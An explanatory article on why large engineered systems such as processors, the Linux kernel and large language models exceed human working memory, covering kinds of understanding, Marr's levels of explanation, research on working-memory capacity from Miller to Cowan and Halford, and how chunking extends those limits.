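# Cognitive limits on human understanding of large engineered systems

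## What it means to understand a large system

Large engineered systems, such as computer processors and operating systems, have far more parts than a person can think about at once. Working memory, where a person holds and relates information while thinking, has room for only a few items. People still design these systems, repair them and rely on them every day. Psychologists, engineers and, more recently, AI researchers have studied how people manage this and how much of such a system anyone understands.

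### Four systems and their sizes

A processor is the part of a computer that carries out a program's instructions. It consists mostly of transistors, which are electrical switches. The voltage at one terminal of a transistor controls whether current can flow between two others. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, which outputs a 1 or a 0 based on its inputs and a fixed rule. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1.

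The MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in home computers such as the Apple II, has 3,510 transistors, or 4,528 counting those that act only as resistors, according to *Intel x86 documentation has more pages* (2013). Vera, a central processor that Nvidia announced in January 2026, has 227 billion according to Wccftech, which is about 65 million times as many. Rubin, its companion graphics processor, has 336 billion according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026).

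Programmers mostly ignore the transistors and work with the instruction set, the list of basic operations a processor can perform, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. That list has grown too. In a comment under *Intel x86 documentation has more pages*, one programmer recalled fitting the 6502's instructions on a one-page cheat sheet. Intel's 2011 processor manuals ran to 4,181 pages, which is more than the number of switching transistors in the 6502.

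Source code is text that people write in a programming language and that other programs translate into a processor's instructions. The kernel of an operating system is the core program that shares out the processor and memory and operates the hardware. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, sk counted 43.2 million lines across all files in a June 2026 development version of the Linux kernel, of which about 32.4 million were code. Reading that code at one line per second, eight hours a day without a day off, would take just over three years.

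A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large collection of numbers, called parameters, instead of on rules that people wrote. It has many simple units. Each one multiplies its inputs by some of the parameters, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed formula. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs come close to the desired ones. A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Kimi K3, a large language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to its product site, Kimi (2026). In August 2026 it was the largest open model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, as The Next Web's *Nvidia is building a trillion-parameter open model* reported.

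Counts of transistors, lines of code and parameters can't be converted into one another. Even within one system, the raw count can mislead. The largest driver in Linux (a driver is the code for one kind of device) is for AMD's graphics chips and has about 6.35 million lines, as sk reports. But it includes big files of hardware definitions that are mostly generated data, and nobody needs to understand those the way they need to understand how the kernel allocates memory.

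### Predicting, explaining, repairing, verifying

People use "understand" for several abilities, and a person can have some of them without the others, even for a very small device. One example is a circuit that adds two four-digit binary numbers, each from 0 to 15. It has four identical stages. Each stage receives one digit from each number and a carry from its neighbour on the right, then outputs one digit of the sum and passes a carry to its neighbour on the left. This is the column addition that children learn, done in base two.

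Someone who can add can predict every output of an adding circuit without knowing that it has stages. Medicine sometimes relies on this kind of knowledge. In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) cite cochlear and retinal implants, whose makers try to reproduce the inputs and outputs of a damaged neural system. They argue that this may be enough to know what the system computes, but that it doesn't explain how the system computes it.

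Unlike the shopkeeper, an engineer who knows about the carries can explain why the circuit takes longer to add 7 and 1 than to add 8 and 1. In the first sum a carry passes through three stages in turn, while the second produces no carry.

Now suppose the carry from the second stage to the third breaks and always reads 0. The circuit still answers 5 for 4 + 1, but it answers 0 for 3 + 1, and every wrong answer is too small by four. A technician whose chart says to replace the second stage when answers are four too small can repair the circuit without knowing why the chart works. The engineer, who knows why, may be unable to find the second stage on the board. The biologist Lazebnik treated repair as the test of understanding in an essay on whether a biologist could fix a radio. The technician's example suggests that one successful repair is weak evidence of understanding, and that a better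 test would require repairs and changes the chart does not list.

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, the statement of what it should do. A clerk with no knowledge of circuits could verify the four-digit adder by checking all 256 pairs of numbers against a printed table. A 64-digit adder has 2^128 pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, which is too many to check, so the clerk needs an argument. A short one starts from the fact that, in every stage, the two input digits plus the incoming carry equal the sum digit plus twice the outgoing carry, because the next column is worth double. If we multiply each stage's equation by the value of its column and add the equations, each carry between two stages appears once on either side and cancels. This shows that the two input numbers, plus any carry into the first stage, equal the output number with its final carry. The argument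 holds for an adder of any width, but it covers only the design, and a particular chip may still have a broken wire.

### The whole at once, and who does the understanding

People who follow that argument consider one stage and the connection between two neighbouring stages, then rely on repetition to cover all 64. They understand any part on demand, meaning that for any place in the circuit they can work out, in reasonable time, what happens there and why. Holding every part and connection in mind at once is a much stricter standard. Even the four-digit adder has eight input digits and three internal carries, which is already more than most people can keep in mind together.

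Someone who understands each part of a system can still miss properties of the whole. The time the adder takes depends on the longest run of carries, which is a property of the row rather than of any single stage. A person who had studied one stage thoroughly but never thought about the row would not expect a 64-digit version to be slow. Kopetz (2013), in *System-of-Systems Complexity*, calls such properties emergent and gives the example of deadlock in a network of computers, where the machines wait for one another and none can proceed. Deadlock can occur even when each machine is working exactly as its designers intended.

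A team can also understand a large system, in a useful sense, if its members can work out answers together, even when none of them could have done so alone. More than 2,000 developers contributed changes to Linux 7.1, over 300 of them for the first time, according to sk. Most parts of the kernel probably have somebody who can explain them, but that does not mean the developers as a group can answer any question about it. Some questions concern how two parts interact, and the two people who know those parts may never have talked.

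Teams also lose knowledge of the systems they built. According to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, the paper designs of the 6502 processor are long gone, so three enthusiasts, Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman, had to recover the circuit from the chips. They stripped the casings with sulfuric acid, photographed the chips through a microscope and used the images to list all 3,510 transistors and their connections.

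Checking a system is also different from understanding it. The clerk with the printed table establishes that the small adder is correct without anyone having to understand how it works.

### Marr's three levels

The vision neuroscientist David Marr thought that much confusion about brains and computers came from mixing up different kinds of explanation. He illustrated this with a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982).

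At the top level the question is what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds because of what people expect from shopping: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and a refund should cancel a purchase. These four rules are not quite enough to define addition, though Marr held that they were. A register that could count only to 15 and then started again from 0 would obey all four, but would charge one dollar for goods worth seventeen. A fifth rule, that a priced item always raises the total, excludes such a register. Marr was still right that the reason for adding lies in how shopping works, and that examining the register's wiring would not reveal it.

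The middle level is the procedure and the way the machine represents its numbers. The cash register might use decimal or binary digits, and it might add from right to left with carries or in some other way. The bottom level is the physical device. A cash register and a child with a pencil may follow the same procedure on completely different hardware. Marr's most extreme example was a computer built from Tinkertoys, a wooden building set, which played tic-tac-toe by a standard method that cannot lose.

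Marr held that complete understanding requires all three levels, but that they depend on one another only loosely, so some facts need explaining at just one or two of them. The shopkeeper can predict what the adder will do using only the top level. The engineer's explanation of why 7 + 1 is slow belongs to the middle level, and the explanation of the broken carry belongs to the bottom. Marr thought the top level was the most important and the most neglected by researchers. He compared studying perception only through neurons to studying bird flight only through feathers.

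The number of levels need not be three. An earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), had four, and an ordinary computer has at least source code, an instruction set, gates and transistors between its purpose and its physics. It matters more that someone can usually describe each level of a machine that people designed, because someone had to think about that level to build it. In a neural network, engineers choose the task and the arithmetic of the units, but training determines the procedure in between, and nobody writes that procedure down.

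### Understanding as a faithful summary

A person can simulate a system completely without understanding how it works. The three people who recovered the 6502 processor's circuit fed their list of transistors to a simple simulator, which now runs real 6502 programs in a web browser and can, for practical purposes, predict anything the chip will do. Someone who had the simulator but knew nothing else about the 6502 would in effect have a second 6502 that is easier to probe. They would still have to find out how it works, which can be hard. After trying their field's standard methods on this processor, the neuroscientists Jonas and Kording doubted that such methods would yield real understanding, however much data one had. The same problem occurs on a larger scale with neural networks. Gurushankar and Grover cite Gao and Ganguli's observation that researchers can simulate an artificial neural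 network completely, yet most would still readily accept that they do not understand it.

Gurushankar and Grover propose that to understand a system is to have a faithful summary of it. The summary has to be much shorter than the system, which excludes a stored simulation. It also has to preserve both how the system works and what it outputs. They test this by asking whether someone could use the summary to find a smallest set of changes that would give the system a desired new behaviour.

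The adder passes this test easily. Its description is short, "64 identical stages, each sending its carry to the next", and it shows how to turn the adder into a subtractor by flipping every digit of the second number, feeding a 1 into the first carry and ignoring the last one. Someone with only a table of all the sums would have to write a new table to subtract.

Their formal version requires a program of limited length that takes the desired behaviour as input and returns the changes to make. They prove that, under certain assumptions, no general method can produce such a program for every system. The proof rests on Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. This limit would apply even to a thinker with unlimited working memory, so it is not a cognitive one. It rules out only universal methods, and they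 successfully work out several particular systems in the same paper.

The proposal has two difficulties as an account of human understanding. First, a short summary can be useless to its reader. An engineer learns nearly everything about the circuit above from its name, "ripple-carry adder", while the shopkeeper learns nothing. For this reason, Kopetz treats complexity as a relation between a system and an observer, and suggests measuring it by the time the intended observers need to understand a model of the system. Second, some systems may have no short summary. Each line in a long list of hardware definitions can record a separate fact, so a summary that dropped half the lines would be wrong about half the hardware. How well people can understand a trained neural network depends greatly on whether it is more like the adder or the list.

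For systems that can be summarized, Kopetz recommends a hierarchy of models, each simple enough for a person to handle and each refining the one above it. If this works for every system, a small working memory slows people down but doesn't limit the size of the systems they can understand. If some systems instead contain a step that no one can break into smaller ones, or have parts too entangled to study one at a time, then working memory does limit what people can understand, and larger teams or longer study may not raise that limit.

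## How many things a person can hold in mind at once

The best-known figure for the size of working memory is seven items, from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. Later experiments point to about four. Both figures describe how many items people can store for a few seconds. To understand a machine, people also have to work out how its parts affect one another, and psychologists have measured that ability separately.

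### Miller's two limits

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, compared two kinds of experiment whose results looked alike. In one kind, people identify a single stimulus. Pollack, for example, played listeners a tone, asked them to identify it by number and then told them the right answer. Listeners never confused the tones when there were only two or three, rarely did with four, and often did with five or more.

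Miller measured such results in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities. As Pollack increased the number of tones from 2 to 14, the information in listeners' answers about the tones levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to telling about six tones apart without error. Spacing the tones more widely barely helped. People who could tell five high tones apart, and also five low ones, could not tell all ten apart when Pollack mixed them. Other researchers had found limits of 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for saltiness and up to 3.9 for the position of a pointer. The average across all the stimuli Miller collected was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories.

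In the other kind of experiment, people hear a list and repeat it, and they can usually manage about seven decimal digits. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so seven carry about 23. Miller at first supposed that memory, like judgement, had a fixed capacity in bits. If so, people should manage 23 binary digits, at one bit each, but only two or three words drawn from a list of 1,000, at about ten bits each. Hayes tested this and found that people could repeat about nine binary digits or five words. The words carry about 50 bits and the binary digits nine, so the information people remembered varied more than fivefold, while the number of items varied less than twofold.

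Miller concluded that the limit on judgement is measured in bits and the limit on memory in chunks, which are groups of items that a person has learned to treat as one unit. Hayes's five words contained about 15 speech sounds, but an English speaker remembers them as five chunks. Because the two limits were of different kinds, finding both near seven was no evidence of a common cause, and Miller suspected "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Rules that limit programmers to seven of something therefore rest on a number that Miller himself did not take very seriously. Engineers can also avoid the limit on judgement by using a measuring instrument, but the limit on memory is harder to avoid.

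### From seven to about four

Cowan (2015) observes in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* that psychologists did rather little research on the numerical limit for about 40 years. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) argued that the span of seven reflects both a small memory store and the tricks people use to get around its limit. Someone might recall eight digits by silently repeating five while holding the other three in mind. People also group items as they hear them. To measure the store alone, an experimenter has to use items that are already familiar units and prevent people from repeating or grouping them.

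One way to measure how many things a person can hold in mind is to briefly show them more than they can retain. Sperling flashed arrays of letters, such as three rows of four, for about a twentieth of a second. People could report about four letters whatever the size of the array. They briefly had access to more, because when a tone immediately after the flash indicated which row to report, they could report most or all of it. When the tone came a second later, they could report only about 1.3 letters from the row, equivalent to about four across three rows.

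Cowan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with sound. People played a rhyming game on a screen while ignoring lists of digits in their headphones. Occasionally the game stopped and they had to report the latest list. Adults got about 3.5 digits in the right positions, however long the list was, compared with 5.4 when they had been listening. Individual scores for the ignored lists ranged from about two to nearly six.

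Another method makes rehearsal difficult by having people repeat "the" while they listen. Cowan derived 17 estimates of capacity from nine studies that did this with short, familiar words. Sixteen were between three and five, and the other was 2.4. Judging the number of objects shows a similar limit. In 1871, Jevons threw handfuls of beans into a box and guessed their number at a glance. In over a thousand trials, he was always right when there were four or fewer. Cowan put the average capacity at three to five chunks.

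This agreement is impressive, but Cowan chose which experiments to include. He left out nonsense words, long words and lists presented in groups, giving a reason for each. For most of the studies he kept, nobody had directly checked whether people were grouping the items. A few experiments that met his conditions gave lower numbers, such as 2.0 proverbs and 2.7 components of Chinese characters. He suspected that the proverb figure came from a flawed method of estimation and that people had confused similar shapes in the Chinese character experiment.

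A better test is to create the chunks in the laboratory, so that the experimenter knows what they are. In *Constant Capacity in an Immediate Serial-Recall Task*, Cowan, Chen and Rouder (2004) gave people varying amounts of training on pairs of words. People recalled more words after more training, but the number of chunks they recalled stayed about the same, counting each learned pair or single word as one chunk.

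Chen and Cowan then compared lists of learned word pairs with lists of single words (reviewed in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026). When people could recall the words in any order, they did about as well with six pairs as with six single words, though the pairs contained twice as many words. When they had to recall the words in exact order, four pairs were about as hard as eight single words. The number of words mattered in this case, presumably because longer lists take longer to rehearse. When Chen and Cowan prevented rehearsal in a later experiment (*Core verbal working-memory capacity*, 2009), people recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or pairs and however long the list was. In further work with familiar triples such as "leather brief case", people also recalled three or four chunks.

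### Slots or a shared resource

Counting chunks makes sense only if a chunk is either in working memory or not. This is true under the slot theory, in which working memory has three or four slots, each slot holds one object, and a person stores nothing about the rest. Under the resource theory, people divide a limited resource, perhaps attention, among all the items, so each added item makes their memory of the others a little vaguer.

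The theories predict different mistakes. Suppose someone sees several coloured squares and, a second later, has to point to the colour of one of them on a colour wheel. If memory has three slots and there were six squares, the person has an even chance of having stored the one being tested. Half of the answers should be about as accurate as with three squares, and the other half should be guesses scattered evenly around the wheel. If the squares share a resource, the answers should stay centred on the right colour but spread more widely with each added square, even from one square to two.

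Luck and Vogel, whose experiments Cowan cites, found evidence for slots. They showed people 1 to 12 coloured squares for a tenth of a second, then, after a short gap, a second display in which one square might have changed colour. People were nearly perfect at noticing a change with up to three squares, slightly worse with four and much worse with more. They could also remember the size, tilt, colour and central gap of a set of bars as easily as any one of these properties, which makes sense if each object takes one slot however many properties it has.

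But people do seem to hold fewer objects in mind when the objects are more detailed. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, Alvarez and Cavanagh found that people could hold four to five colours but only one or two shaded cubes. Someone who thinks memory has a fixed number of slots could reply that people stored several cubes, but too coarsely to notice when one changed into a similar one.

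Both sides have since revised their theories. Slot theorists now allow several slots to hold copies of one object, which would make memory more precise when there are few objects. Resource theorists allow the shares to vary, so that some items get almost nothing and the answers about them look like guesses. The two theories' predictions are now hard to tell apart. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* reports growing agreement that attention limits working memory, but continuing dispute over how to define and measure that limit. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (himself a party to the dispute) see abundant evidence for a limit of three or four objects, at least for simple visual items of one type. They cite recordings of a brain signal that grows with the number of objects and behaves similarly for coloured squares, letters and words.

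For someone studying an unfamiliar machine, the two theories differ mostly in the errors they predict. The person's picture of the machine will be missing whole components if the slot theory is right, but will contain all the components with unreliable details if the resource theory is right.

### Why the limit exists

Nobody has established why working memory is so small. Some of the evidence is a poor fit for an older explanation, that memories fade within seconds unless people rehearse them. Jones and colleagues showed people a series of dots in different places and asked them to point to the dots in order. Cowan reports that people did almost as well after 30 seconds as straight away, so something other than time was limiting them. He calculates that they got about 3.5 dots right in a series of four, 3.8 in a series of seven and 3.2 in a series of ten.

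Cowan thinks the limit is on attention. On his account, a great deal of long-term memory can be active at once, but a person can attend to only about four parts of it. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan describe what attention holds as pointers. In programming, a pointer is a number that gives the location of some data in a computer's memory, and it takes up the same room whether the data is one letter or a whole book. This would explain why a learned pair of words takes up no more room than a single word. It does not explain why people can hold only about four pointers.

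Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, proposes that the limit is on temporary bindings, the connections between an item and its current place or role. His participants studied lists of words, then had to recall a word chosen at random from the list. They made more errors with longer lists, and the wrong answer was nearly always another word from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one went. Oberauer analysed the answers with one model in which memories are all-or-nothing and another in which they vary in strength, so his conclusion does not depend on which side is right in the argument about slots.

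If Oberauer is right, engineering is especially demanding mental work, because so much of it is keeping track of which value is where. Someone tracing a sum through the four-digit adder will remember that its digits are 0s and 1s but may well forget which of the carries was the 1.

### From storing to reasoning

Someone adding 79 and 86 in their head has to remember the 5 from the units column while working on the tens. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) point out in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* that remembering this partial result is only storage, whereas adding 9 and 6 requires using both numbers together. They propose that psychologists measure the limits of thought by how much information people can use together.

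One measure of how much a person must hold in mind is relational complexity, the number of variables they must consider together to take one step of reasoning. If someone chooses a restaurant based only on how much money they have, there are two variables, the money and the restaurant. The importance of the occasion adds a third, and it may matter more when the person has plenty of money. Hunger adds a fourth, since it might make the person extravagant, but only if they are not really poor. Nobody can then judge the effect of hunger without also knowing about the money. These interactions make the choice hard, because if each factor simply added a fixed sum to the budget, people could consider them one at a time.

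Halford and colleagues rate a task by its most complex step, assuming the person uses the least demanding method available. Counting a box of peas takes many steps, but none of them is complex. One stage of the adder has five variables: two input digits, an incoming carry, a sum digit and an outgoing carry. But a person can add the two digits, then add the carry, and read each output off the total. (A total of 2, for example, means a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1.) None of these steps relates more than three variables, so the stage has a relational complexity of three.

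The sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" is hard to understand, even though it has only nine words, all of them easy. It means that the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept, but readers can't be sure of any of this until they have worked through the whole sentence.

Halford and colleagues estimated from earlier studies of working memory that adults can handle about one relation among four variables at a time. They call this a soft limit. When a problem exceeds it, people either split the problem into steps or treat several variables as one, which hides how those variables relate.

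### The 2005 experiment

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested this limit directly. They used problems about statistical interactions because people could not easily split them into steps. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another. For instance, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In a three-way interaction, the size of that difference depends on a third variable, such as whether the cake has icing. Four-way and five-way interactions each add another variable.

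The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all used to reading this kind of data. They saw bar graphs of invented data on everyday topics, each with an incomplete written description that they had to complete to match the graph. Every variable had two values, so a three-way interaction took 8 bars, a four-way interaction 16 and a five-way interaction 32. More bars and words might by themselves make a problem harder, so the researchers compared each three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, which also has 8 bars, and each four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems.

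*How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005) describes a study in which participants were significantly slower and less accurate on interactions among four variables than among three, and did no better than chance with five. Their confidence fell too. A typical comment on the four-variable problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". The researchers concluded that four variables are about the most that people can relate at once.

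Whether the number is exactly four depends on how one counts. By the rule in the restaurant example, a four-way interaction relates five variables, the four that affect how much people like a cake and the liking itself. The researchers arrive at four because they worded the descriptions so that readers would treat "the preference for fresh over frozen" as a single thing. That seems reasonable, but it means the limit of four already includes some chunking, which the experimenters encouraged. The sample was small, but the participants read such graphs as part of their work and still failed at five-way interactions.

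### Familiar material, paper and time

Engineers seldom work under the conditions of these experiments. Cowan expects that real tasks such as problem-solving draw on rehearsal and long-term memory as well as the small store, so people at work may handle far more than four items. Even in the laboratory, the number of items people can hold depends on the kind of material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports spans of about eight for digits, close to six for concrete words, and one or two for shaded cubes. Practice on the task alone has less effect; a graduate student who spent months on tests of visual capacity like Luck and Vogel's reached about six objects. This suggests that experience helps mainly by changing what counts as one item.

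Knowing the items well helps less when the difficulty lies in how they relate. Halford and colleagues discuss a problem from Sweller: If Friday is five days after the day before yesterday, what day is tomorrow? Everyone knows the days of the week, but the problem is still hard to solve mentally. It is easy on paper. The day before yesterday is today minus two, and five days after that is today plus three. If today plus three is Friday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday.

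Paper to write on would also have changed the 2005 experiment. The participants had the data in front of them but nowhere to put intermediate results. To work out a five-way interaction on paper, someone can subtract the 32 bars in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get 8, and continue until one number is left. This takes 31 subtractions, each relating only three numbers. Anyone who can subtract could find out whether there is an interaction and in which direction it goes, though they might not be able to say what the result means for the cakes. Mathematicians calculate in five dimensions without difficulty by writing down the coordinates and dealing with a few at a time. Halford says in the university's article that people could not understand a five-dimensional world, but that may be true only of picturing one.

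Extra time lets a person take more steps, but somebody has to find the steps first. Halford and colleagues note that people feel the load of Sweller's problem most while planning how to solve it, because they must relate several parts of the sentence before they can see how to separate them. Once somebody has found a good way to split a problem, others can learn it, and following it may take much less working memory than finding it did. Halford is more worried about work such as coordinating firefighters, where time is short and circumstances may be unusual. The university quotes him as warning that people in these situations may fall back on a simplified version of the task that leaves something out, and so make the wrong decision.

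## How chunking extends the limit and what it costs

Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks?*, illustrates chunking with the string AWOLNASAMIA. It has eleven letters, more than most people can repeat after seeing them once, but someone who notices that it consists of AWOL, NASA and MIA has only three things to remember. The string is no easier for someone who doesn't know the acronyms, so whether a group of letters is a chunk depends on the reader as well as the letters.

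### How to recognise a chunk

Psychologists can't observe a chunk directly, so they look for its effects on recall. Items in the same chunk are strongly associated, so a person who recalls one usually recalls the next quickly and correctly. Errors and pauses are more common between chunks. If someone reciting the eleven letters tends to hesitate after AWOL and after NASA, and either remembers all of NASA or forgets all of it, they have probably stored the letters as three chunks.

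The number of chunks a person recalls can depend on the counting method. Gilchrist imagines a person who reads "The man ordered a scone and waited for his coffee" and recalls "The man ordered a scone waited coffee". One method counts one chunk because all the words come from the same sentence, while another counts three because it treats each gap in the wording as a boundary. Both methods measure only what people retrieve, and Gilchrist thinks that learning how people form chunks will also require brain recordings and computer models.

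People can create chunks on purpose by recoding. Norris, Kalm and Hall (2019), in *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, retell the best-known case, from Miller's paper. A man named Smith taught himself to convert each group of three binary digits into one digit from 0 to 7, so that 101 became 5. He could remember about 12 converted digits and convert them back to recite about 36 binary digits, while most people can recite about nine.

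Recoding takes practice and time, however. Glanzer and Fleishman trained people for nine days to read binary digits in Smith's way, then showed them nine digits for half a second. They did worse than people who had learned to describe the digits in plain English or had used their own method. In another experiment that Norris and colleagues describe, people spent 28 sessions learning to convert groups of four binary digits. The training gave them an advantage of 40 to 50 percentage points when the digits came slowly, but only about 10 when they came four times as fast.

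### Chess masters

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, but are better at picking moves worth considering. They could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. For positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. The master complained that some positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces and made no sense to him. With calmer positions, he placed 81% of the pieces correctly, against 49% for the amateur and 33% for the beginner.

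When Chase and Simon scattered the same pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. His advantage therefore came from knowing chess rather than from a better general memory. It didn't come from remembering particular games either, because he recognised four of the nine calmer positions within a second but rebuilt them hardly any better than the other five.

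To find the chunks, Chase and Simon also filmed the players copying a position that stayed in view. Pieces placed after a single glance usually followed one another within two seconds, but the gap was longer when the player looked at the position again. In the memory test, too, the players placed pieces in quick bursts with pauses between them, so Chase and Simon treated any pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk. They suggested that short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, while the chunk's contents stay in long-term memory. A master with room for about five labels, each for four or five pieces, could then remember 20 pieces or more.

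Later work has largely supported the two-second boundary but corrected other findings. Masters in a newer version of the experiment used substantially larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study. Strong players also have a fairly reliable advantage with random positions, perhaps because even a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance. The 1973 study tested only one master on a handful of random boards, which was too few to reveal this advantage.

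By the usual estimate, a chess player has to learn about 50,000 patterns to become a master. Many of these patterns seem to be tied to a particular part of the board, because masters remember a position less well when an experimenter mirrors it. Chunks let experts hold more information in the same small working memory, but only for the kind of material they have studied.

### The student who could recall 79 digits

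Anders Ericsson, one of the two psychologists who trained Steve Faloon, recalls in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that Faloon was about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped to find. At first he could repeat about seven digits. Chase and Ericsson (1979) reported that he reached 38 after about six months of practice and 70 a year later. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) reports that his span eventually reached 79 digits, after more than 230 hours in the laboratory.

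Faloon was a long-distance runner, and he remembered many groups of digits as running times. A runner can think of 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even in groups of four, 79 digits make about 20 groups, roughly five times as many as working memory holds.

Chase and Ericsson concluded that skilled people use bigger chunks in working memory and also store new information in long-term memory as it arrives. They attach the information to cues that they will have later, which lets them retrieve it quickly. Their working memory in effect grows with their skill. Chase and Ericsson apply the same theory to an expert in mental calculation and to a waiter who memorised orders.

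Faloon does not seem to have been a special case. In *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, two young adults with average spans learned to reproduce 80 to 90 digits through a training programme based on Chase and Ericsson's theory. The 1980 paper suggests that, with a suitable system and enough practice, there is seemingly no limit to memory performance.

That may be true of reciting lists, but reciting 79 digits never requires a person to relate more than a few of them at once. An engineer with Faloon's skill could memorise the settings of 79 switches and still be unable to work out what would happen if five of them changed together.

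### Whether a chunk takes up one place

If every chunk took up one place in working memory, whatever its size, then grouping some items in a list into chunks would leave more room for the other items. Suppose someone has four places and hears a list of six words. If two of the words form a familiar pair, the list has only five chunks, and the four unpaired words should also be easier to remember.

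Norris and colleagues tested this against another explanation, called redintegration, in which people store every word separately and each memory fades a little. Someone who half remembers "grass" and "seed" can work out both words because they know the phrase "grass seed". Familiar pairs would then help people remember the words in those pairs but would not free room for other words.

In the first experiment, 28 people saw lists of seven words while repeating "the" aloud to prevent rehearsal. Each list contained zero to three familiar pairs. They then picked each word they had seen from a choice of two. They were right about 80% of the time for words in pairs and 73% for single words, and neither figure changed with the number of pairs in the list. Redintegration predicts this result, which contradicts the idea that each pair took up a single place in memory. More thorough training on the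 pairs raised the scores but did not change the pattern.

When a list included a familiar group of three words, people remembered the other words better. Norris and colleagues think that converting words into a chunk and back takes effort, and that the saving outweighs this effort for three words but not for two. The improvement was mostly in words that came after the group, because people had already stored the earlier words by the time the chunk arrived and could not go back and store them better.

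Three or four chunks is a good rough guide, but recall also depends on how large the chunks are. Norris and colleagues point out that Chen and Cowan's constant figure of about three chunks held only when the researchers gave credit for words recalled in any position. Cowan and others later tested many list lengths and chunk sizes, and found that recall tended to get worse as the number of words grew, even when the number of chunks stayed the same. In the best-fitting model, some chunks could break into their components and others could be stored in long-term memory.

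Rebuilding memories also sometimes causes people to replace an unusual item with a more common one. For example, people who have to remember "lisp" sometimes recall "list". Suppose that a faded memory fits "lisp" three times as well as "list", but "list" is 30 times as common. Bayes' rule multiplies how well each word fits by how likely it was to begin with, which makes "list" ten times as probable as "lisp", so a person who guesses sensibly will get it wrong. Similarly, an engineer who half remembers an unusual circuit could recall the standard one and feel sure of it.

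People also need time to access the contents of a chunk. Huang and Awh (2018), in *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels*, showed people eight coloured patches for less than half a second, then pointed to one position and asked which of two colours had been there. When the colours always came in the same pairs, people remembered about 4.8 of them instead of 3.5, but took nearly a fifth of a second longer to answer. In a further experiment, knowing the pairs added 1.35 remembered items for people who had two and a half seconds to respond, but only 0.13 for people who had one second. The delay doesn't show whether people had stored a label or were rebuilding a faded pair, since either could take time. Either way, someone who has to react quickly may get little help from the contents of their chunks.

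### Chunks within chunks

People remember a phone number more easily in groups of two or three digits, even if they have never seen those groups before. Slight pauses between the groups are enough to help. *Hierarchical Working Memory and a New Magic Number* (Zhong, Katkov and Tsodyks, 2024) calls these groups chunks too, though people form them on the spot instead of learning them beforehand. The paper examines how many items a person could hold by grouping the groups as well.

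Zhong and colleagues base their answer on a simulated network of neurons. Each item has its own cluster of neurons, and the clusters take turns firing in short bursts. A burst briefly strengthens the connections (synapses) within its cluster, which lets the cluster fire again on its next turn. If there are too many clusters, some wait too long and can't fire again. With the settings the researchers chose, the network could hold four items.

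When the input pauses, an additional cluster starts to fire. It silences the clusters for the items that have just arrived and takes a turn in their place, so it works as a temporary label for the group. If the label's cluster switches off within tens of seconds, the silenced clusters start firing again, because their connections also undergo a slower strengthening that takes that long to fade. The network lost two of six items when they arrived without a pause, but with a pause after the third it could recover all six, one group at a time.

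Labels can have labels of their own, but a person who opens one group has to keep the labels of the unopened groups active. Suppose a person who can keep four things active in working memory groups eight words, A to H, into the pairs AB, CD, EF and GH, then joins the first two pairs into one half and the last two into another. At rest, only the labels for the two halves are active. Opening the first half replaces its label with labels for AB and CD, so three labels are active. Opening AB replaces its label with the words A and B. Working memory is now full, with only two of the eight words in it alongside the labels for CD and the second half.

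In general, opening a group with c members uses c − 1 extra places. If the groups have c₁ members at the first level, c₂ at the second and so on, a person with room for C active things needs

1 + (c₁ − 1) + (c₂ − 1) + … ≤ C,

and can hold c₁ × c₂ × … items. When C is 4, there are three extra places to spend. Spending all three on one level gives a single group of four items. One level of two and one of three gives six items, and three levels of two give eight. Pairs are always at least as good as larger groups, because each further level of pairs uses one place and doubles the total. The most a person can hold is therefore

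M* = 2^(C−1),

which is 8 when C is 4. It would be 4 for someone with room for three active things and 16 for someone with room for five.

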